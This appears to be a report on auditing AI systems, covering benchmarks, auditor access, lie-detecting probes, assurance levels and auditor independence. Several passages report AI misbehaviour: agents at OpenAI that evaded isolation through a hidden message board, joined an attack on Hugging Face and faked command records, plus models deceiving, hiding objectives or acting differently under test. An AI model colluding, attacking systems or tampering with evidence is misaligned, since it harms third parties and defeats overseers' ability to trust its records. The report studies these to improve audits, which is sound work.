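| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 80% |
| C | 20 | 8 | 72 | 8% | 29% | 10% |

B and C give the same number of wrong answers, but B's hallucination rate is eight times as high. B answers more questions correctly, so there are fewer left on which it could respond "I don't know". But when C gives an answer, it is wrong much more often than B. The last column is more useful to someone who wants a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, while the column before it is more useful to someone who will act on any answer the model gives.

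The real results show the same effect. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy in the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is roughly the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% of responses that weren't correct, so its hallucination rate must have been over 50%. The lowest hallucination rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%, a rate that a model can achieve by declining most of the questions it can't answer.

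The rate also depends on the questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that the questions were chosen to be hard for leading models and that models must answer from memory. In ordinary use, people ask easier questions and many chatbots can search the web. In October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell, although the models hadn't changed.

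### Why a good benchmark score may not predict behaviour in use

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It doesn't cover the instructions, documents or users specific to the council's chatbot, so a model that answers graduate-level science questions could still confuse this year's housing-benefit rules with last year's. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft guidance for comment. The guidance is for people who run benchmarks, but the agency acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST wants organisations to use its draft TEVV-Athlon framework to build their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones.

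Scores can also be too high if a model saw the questions in training or its developer tuned it to the test. Keeping the questions secret helps. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions in its overall index to prevent gaming, and dropped a science test on which leading models had become too good to tell apart. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. But leaked questions don't always make a difference. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models' scores on public and private questions in the hallucination test differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

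Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the Artificial Analysis index, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's opinion, not a controlled comparison, but it describes a risk for any auditor who tests a system with an AI grader similar to the one that helped train it.

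### Retesting and monitoring

An audit report should give the date, the system's version and settings, the source of the sample, the uncertainty intervals for the results and anything the auditor couldn't test. The auditor should also keep the full inputs, outputs and grades so someone else can check the work. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the results still apply after an update.

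Updates can make a system worse at one task while improving it overall. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that the test score fell because the model was more likely to leave out key facts. The overall score would have misled a company that used the model for such questions.

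Retesting is more informative if the auditor reuses some of the same questions. Suppose the council's chatbot made 12 errors in 400 answers before an update and makes 20 after it. If the two sets of questions were different, the increase could easily be due to chance. If they were the same, the auditor can see which answers changed. Suppose nine went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. If the update made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The auditor should keep the reused questions secret so that the developer can't tune the chatbot to them, and should also add some new ones.

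Between audits, the council could have an officer grade 50 randomly chosen answers a week. At an error rate of 3%, the officer would find about six errors every four weeks, so finding 12 would be a good reason to investigate. The council can also track how often its staff overrule the chatbot. Complaints are less useful, because a resident who is wrongly told that she isn't entitled to housing benefit may never find out that the answer was wrong.

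Monitoring reveals problems only after they have affected people, and it often doesn't explain them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore combine analysis of data, models and results with interviews of the people involved at every stage, from first design to monitoring. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They describe this evidence as early and say larger and longer studies are needed.

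Even years of monitoring the hiring tool wouldn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, the employer would have to interview or hire some low-scoring applicants chosen at random, and few employers are likely to do that voluntarily.

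## How much access does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can estimate how often the council's chatbot gives wrong advice with little more than the web page that residents use, but needs the vendor's files and staff to find out whether the vendor knew about the errors before it sold the chatbot. The laws described so far seldom specify how much access an auditor gets. Illinois will let auditors see whatever is "reasonably necessary", and New York City lets them work entirely from records that the employer or vendor supplies. Auditors of the most capable models have mostly had to negotiate access with each company.

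### From the public product to the company's files

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same page or app as any user | Whether ordinary users can get wrong or harmful outputs |
| Programming interface | A way to send thousands of inputs automatically | How often outputs are wrong, and whether changing one trait changes them |
| Probabilities | How likely the model was to give each possible output | How close the model came to a different output |
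| Internal activations | The numbers the model calculates between input and output | Signs of something the output doesn't reveal, such as a lie |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Whether it had already seen the test questions, and which groups are missing |
| Documents and staff | Test reports, logs, minutes and interviews | What the company knew and what it did about it |

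Auditors have black-box access when they can see only inputs and outputs, as with the public product or a basic programming interface. Auditors of the public product can open accounts under invented names, which makes it hard for the company to give them special treatment, an advantage no other kind of access has. But the company may limit the number of questions or change the model halfway through the test. A programming interface usually lets the auditor choose a version and settings, though it may leave out the public product's filters and hidden instructions.

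Auditors can need far fewer tests if they can see a language model's word probabilities. The model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and then picking one. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request but had a 2% chance of starting its reply with "Sure" instead. An auditor with the probabilities could see that chance from one reply, while an auditor with only the text would need about 50 tries, on average, to see "Sure" once.

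White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal workings. A model passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. An auditor can train a small program to look for patterns in them. An auditor who has the model's weights can also retrain the model, for example to find out whether a model that refuses to discuss a weapon still contains the information needed to make one.

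Training data can help explain a result. If the hiring tool marks down older applicants, the auditor might find that it learned from the decisions of a firm that rarely hired anyone over 50. Documents and staff can reveal things that neither tests of the public model nor access to its weights would, such as a bad test result the company never published or a version that only its employees use.

### Is black-box access enough?

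Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. They wrote that white-box access, which opens up the model's inner workings, lets auditors search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study how the model reaches its answers and retrain it. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. Some other researchers have called black-box access a necessary minimum, while others have argued that the right level depends on the research.

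*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that supports Casper's side. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had teams try to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only a programming interface failed. But the successful team had both, so the comparison can't show whether the weights or the data mattered.

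Goyal and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on access. An auditor also needs data, meaning answers from the model, and computing power to analyse them. If a company won't reveal its model's internals, perhaps it could offer more queries instead. To measure these trade-offs, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's depth of access to the model, its number of queries and its size, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

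| | Measuring fairness | Detecting substituted answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How big is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Does the reported answer really belong to another input? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
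| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

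### Fairness needs data more than access

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. If a hiring tool gave men an average score of 0.50 and women 0.40, the gap would be 0.10. Using more queries reduced the estimate's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

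The gap between two groups is the difference between the averages of the model's outputs for each, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The benefit from computing probably depends more on the method, since an auditor could also calculate the two average scores directly, which takes almost no computing.

A hiring vendor therefore has a weak case if it refuses a fairness audit because its model is a trade secret. The auditor mainly needs many outputs from realistic job applications and does not need access to the model's internals.

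### Catching substituted answers needs access

Suppose an auditor submits a woman's application that a hiring tool would reject, but the company's server secretly runs a different application that the tool accepts and reports that acceptance instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by swapping in an input that reversed the model's prediction but kept its confidence about the same. They tested whether the probe could distinguish honest answers from substituted ones.

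The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect detection. When the probe had only the model's predictions, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an auditor who sees only "accept" can't tell which application produced it.

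Averaged over all query counts and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. That brings the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing, but an auditor would still miss many substitutions. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely did.

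The EU's AI Act lets a notified body examine the model itself only as a last resort. This rule works for a fairness test, but it is riskier if the maker is dishonest, because the notified body may see nothing suspicious in the outputs and have no reason to ask for more access.

### More access can make a lie detector worse

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used existing conversations in which a language model had hidden instructions to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. They trained a separate probe for each of the four models.

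Access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Access to that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers and 0.06 when it did. Extra data didn't fully make up for missing access. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

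The benefit of full access also varied by model. With only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. A law that set the required access based on results from Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with too little.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. A model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, or misdescribed itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on the changed answers.

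More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the changed answers, probes scored highest with word probabilities and modestly lower once they had access to hidden layers. For probes with access to hidden layers, more conversations also lowered the scores on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that these probes learned details specific to the lies in their training, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor who reports that a detector scored 0.99 should therefore also report which lies it was tested on.

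The numbers for fairness and substituted answers come from tiny models with five inputs each, trained on randomly generated data, whereas a real hiring tool may read a whole CV. The language models were real, but the conversations came from a benchmark. Other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, but the study's main charts use the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor, who doesn't know the right answers, couldn't pick out that run. The study is good evidence that different audits need different resources, but the trade-offs will probably differ for real products.

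### How a company could mislead an auditor

A company can mislead an auditor with genuine records by choosing which ones to hand over. Suppose a hiring tool advanced 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer gives the auditor records for 500 of the men, of whom 125 advanced, and 500 of the women, of whom 120 advanced. The auditor would calculate an impact ratio of 0.96 from those records.

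The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample from the full database, or at least by comparing the sample with the company's totals. If the company controls the database too, the auditor could submit some invented applications without warning and check whether they appear in the records.

A company could also give the auditor a more cautious version of its model than customers get. The auditor can ask the same questions through anonymous public accounts and compare the answers, though this won't work for a model that only employees use. Even if the company is honest, a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

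### Secrets, privacy and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Details of how they train models could help competitors. Goyal and colleagues note that even through programming interfaces, outsiders have worked out features of a model, extracted some of its training data and trained other models to imitate it. Training data and users' conversations can also contain personal information.

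Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

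These are mostly reasons to control where auditors work and what they take away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then need a way to check the AI's work, especially if the company supplied the AI.

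Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a version of the first approach. The company considers some safety information too sensitive to publish, so it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and letting the team publish its conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The proposed ASSURE Act also provides for embedded evaluators.

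### Four levels of assurance

If auditors' access differs, readers need to know how much confidence each audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What the audit covers | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
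| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and reruns of some company tests | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception serious enough to matter | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |

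They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally. The two highest levels would need new technology and changes in how companies work. The experiment on substituted answers helps explain why. An auditor who can see a model's activations can catch a substitution more easily, but a determined company could fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer. To detect faked activations, though, the auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples.

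### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of negotiated access after an emergency. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

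OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI added the last one. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

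Within those limits, the investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

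The investigators could check how complete OpenAI's selection of transcripts was only because they also had a separate record, the messages on the board. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. After they pointed out the gaps in their draft report, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

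The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR estimates that at least 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, though all those it found were small, easily spotted experiments.

Data and computing were as important here as in Goyal's experiments. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. But the agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attacking agents. METR caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

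OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR said it had noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its judgement calls during drafting. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

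### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next large assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented".

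METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The depth of METR's access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but METR examined one question rather than risks across the whole company.

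Access to documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which an outsider who had only tested the public models couldn't have done. In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

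Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's main estimate. METR could state its broadest conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help others do it. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself thought had several plausible interpretations.

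METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under the Illinois law, the developer will describe what it has removed from the auditor's report.

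## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

It does matter. The best evidence comes from an experiment in India, where auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported illegal pollution as legal. When outsiders assigned the auditors, paid them and rechecked their work, these false reports fell by about 80%. Most of the AI audits described so far use the first arrangement. An employer in New York or a developer in Illinois chooses and pays its own auditor.

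### How an honest auditor can be too lenient

A company can get a biased audit from an honest auditor if it chooses the auditor after seeing preliminary results. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool needs a bias audit, and many of its records lack the applicant's race or sex. Auditors can reasonably disagree about how to handle those records. Suppose three in ten would use a method that gives an impact ratio of at least 0.8, which is the result the maker wants. If the maker asks four auditors for a preliminary analysis before it hires one, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one will report that result.

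The client can also limit what the auditor examines. OpenAI's agreement with METR's investigators, for example, left out whether the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor who objects to the scope may lose the job, and one who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Brundage and colleagues point out that a ban on fees tied to results doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still think future work or access depends on a favourable finding. Unpaid researchers also depend on access, and according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they risk losing it or facing legal threats if they probe models.

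Even when a test is honest, its published results can mislead if the company chooses which scores to release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites research that found Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

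Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are social rather than financial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies, who often know one another and think alike about risk. Kalkar and her three co-authors all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how this field develops.

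### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made highly polluting plants hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could remove an auditor who filed false reports.

Plants could buy a favourable report cheaply. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

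The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
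- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
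| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it, since auditors still reported far more readings in this range than the colleges found. Firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

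Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because of less water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of the mildest cases.

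The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. The researchers also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

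### What carries over to AI

A city could copy most of this for hiring tools by drawing each auditor at random from a list, charging employers a standard fee and having a second auditor repeat one audit in five. The impact ratio has a fixed formula, so a second auditor with the same records should get the same number. Repeat checks would have caught the New York auditors who reported impossible ratios above 1.

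Repeat checks are harder when there is no agreed way to measure the output. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college used the same equipment and procedure at the same pipe or chimney. But two experts may honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a virus, and a bonus for matching the other expert would reward guessing what that expert will say. The regulator could have both experts grade the same saved answers with the same marking guide, then check whether one is usually more lenient when they disagree. If they disagree on 20 answers and the auditor is more lenient on 18 of them, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the auditor was too lenient or the second expert too strict.

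Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year, and under the new rules they offered to do more audits than there were plants. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them at organisations that specialise in one risk. Choosing at random between three qualified organisations would prevent developers from shopping for an auditor, but it wouldn't help much if all three shared the developers' views.

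The law also has to attach consequences to a bad report. About 10% of the Gujarat plants in the sample had their power or water cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. In New York City, an employer can keep using a tool even if its bias audit has terrible results, so more accurate audits would give employers there less reason to change than the Gujarat plants had.

### Credit ratings before 2008

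Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one it hired. Many of these securities got top ratings and then collapsed.

The agencies also misjudged house prices, so payment wasn't the only cause. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to bias. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more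 business at stake.

In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge upfront, which made it more expensive for banks to shop around. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. The Senate had voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final Act required a study first, and the assignment system never came into force.

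Accounting reform followed a similar course after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted a rule making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt one. In both industries, the client still chooses and pays. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

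### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees and other ties | Readers can see how much the auditor depends on the client | The client still chooses |
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | The auditor earns the same for a bad report | The auditor may still want next year's contract |
| Cooling-off periods | Nobody audits a company they have just left, or joins one they have just audited | Friendships and shared opinions |
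| Rotation | No auditor can keep a client for long | Leniency can still attract the next client |
| Assignment by the state | The client can't shop for an auditor | The client may still restrict access or publication |
| Pooled funding | The client can't reward or punish the auditor through its fee | The auditor may try to please whoever runs the pool |
| Oversight of auditors | A bad auditor can lose the right to work | Little, if the overseer rechecks enough audits |

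Gujarat's original system already included rotating auditors and the power to remove them. Neither worked, because the regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly reviewed them. Laws on AI also mostly rely on the weaker remedies. For example, Illinois and California's SB 813 ban fees that depend on the result but let the company choose its auditor.

Some of these rules are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few companies and experts. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They would also let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no direct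 stake in the company, because a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who understand these models best.

They list several alternatives to payment by the auditee: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. If rejected applicants rarely sue, it has little reason to pay for a thorough bias audit.

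Kalkar and colleagues propose using part of a common fund to pay for a second assessor when a company disputes a finding. Assessors would also record their plan before testing begins, and they could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would make it harder for a company to get a good result by withholding information.

### What does an ISO/IEC 42006 certificate cover?

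A company can also hire a certification body to check whether it qualifies for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems (an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies. It was published in July 2025 and adds AI-specific requirements to an existing standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind (ISO, 2025).

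The strictest rules on conflicts of interest concern consulting. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest when the same people act as auditors and consultants. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bars certification bodies from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They can teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as they don't recommend specific solutions.

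The draft also requires certification bodies to carry liability insurance in proportion to their clients' turnover, and to have a team whose members together understand AI, the relevant law and the client's industry. But the rules don't stop a client from choosing and paying the body that certifies it.

The certificate also doesn't show that anyone has tested the system's outputs. The maker of the hiring tool could earn one by setting a fairness objective, assigning staff to it, reviewing the results and keeping records, even if its tool selected women at 60% of the rate for men. A good certification body would ask what the maker did about that gap, but it wouldn't have to score any applications. A company that wants to put a mark on the product itself needs a separate product-certification scheme.

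### Auditors who rely on the company's own models and logs

Even an auditor whom the state assigns and pays can depend on the auditee for its AI or its evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give an audit three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI shares components with the auditee's, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest is the overall grade. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit gets 0 overall if the auditor uses the auditee's model to analyse what the auditee's AI reports about itself.

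The problem with shared models is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the hiring tool's built-in checker misses 10% of unfair scores, and so does the auditor's AI. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of unfair scores get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same cases, 10% do, and the audit adds nothing. In general, with a miss rate of p for each and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

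share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. Adding more AI graders doesn't help much, because at that correlation nine graders are worth fewer than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, so buying models from different companies may not be enough to make graders independent.

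In one calculation, a company's own audit team, using a different model and well-protected records, would catch and report at least 52% of the faults the company's AI had missed. An outside firm using a model from the same family as the company's would catch and report only 9% for most kinds of fault. These percentages depend on assumed values, including that a model shares 90% of its misses with others in its family, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure real audits. The comparison also leaves out anything human auditors find themselves.

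Auditors can easily avoid some shared mistakes by calculating an impact ratio with a simple formula instead of AI, or by having people regrade a sample of the outputs. METR's investigators had less choice at OpenAI, where their analysis ran on the same model as some of the attacking agents.

Logs need protection from the employer that keeps them. The employer could send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's records, calculated from their contents. If someone later changed a score, the records would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal an applicant whom the employer left out from the start, so the auditor also needs a separate count, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

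Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 and New York City's law both cover who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor and vendor share an AI model or whether the records can be altered. An auditor could therefore meet the city's test of independence while using the vendor's AI to check the vendor's logs.

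## Why do regulators rarely require independent audits?

Opponents of compulsory AI audits argue that the field has no agreed standards and too few qualified auditors, that models change faster than anyone can audit them, and that the cost would fall hardest on small companies. Some evidence supports each argument. But in 2025 California's legislature removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, so a shortage of auditors at the time can't fully explain the decision. Legislators also wanted bills that could pass, and the federal government preferred voluntary arrangements.

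### Nobody agrees on what an audit involves

If a law requires an audit without defining one, two companies can comply with very different amounts of work. Most of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed their own way of auditing, including scorecards, simulations, mobile apps and plug-ins. In aviation, by contrast, auditors must be independent and follow a traceable procedure set by a standard or certification scheme. The review covers only one kind of AI audit, and its search ended in November 2024, so other kinds of audit and more recent methods may be more standardized.

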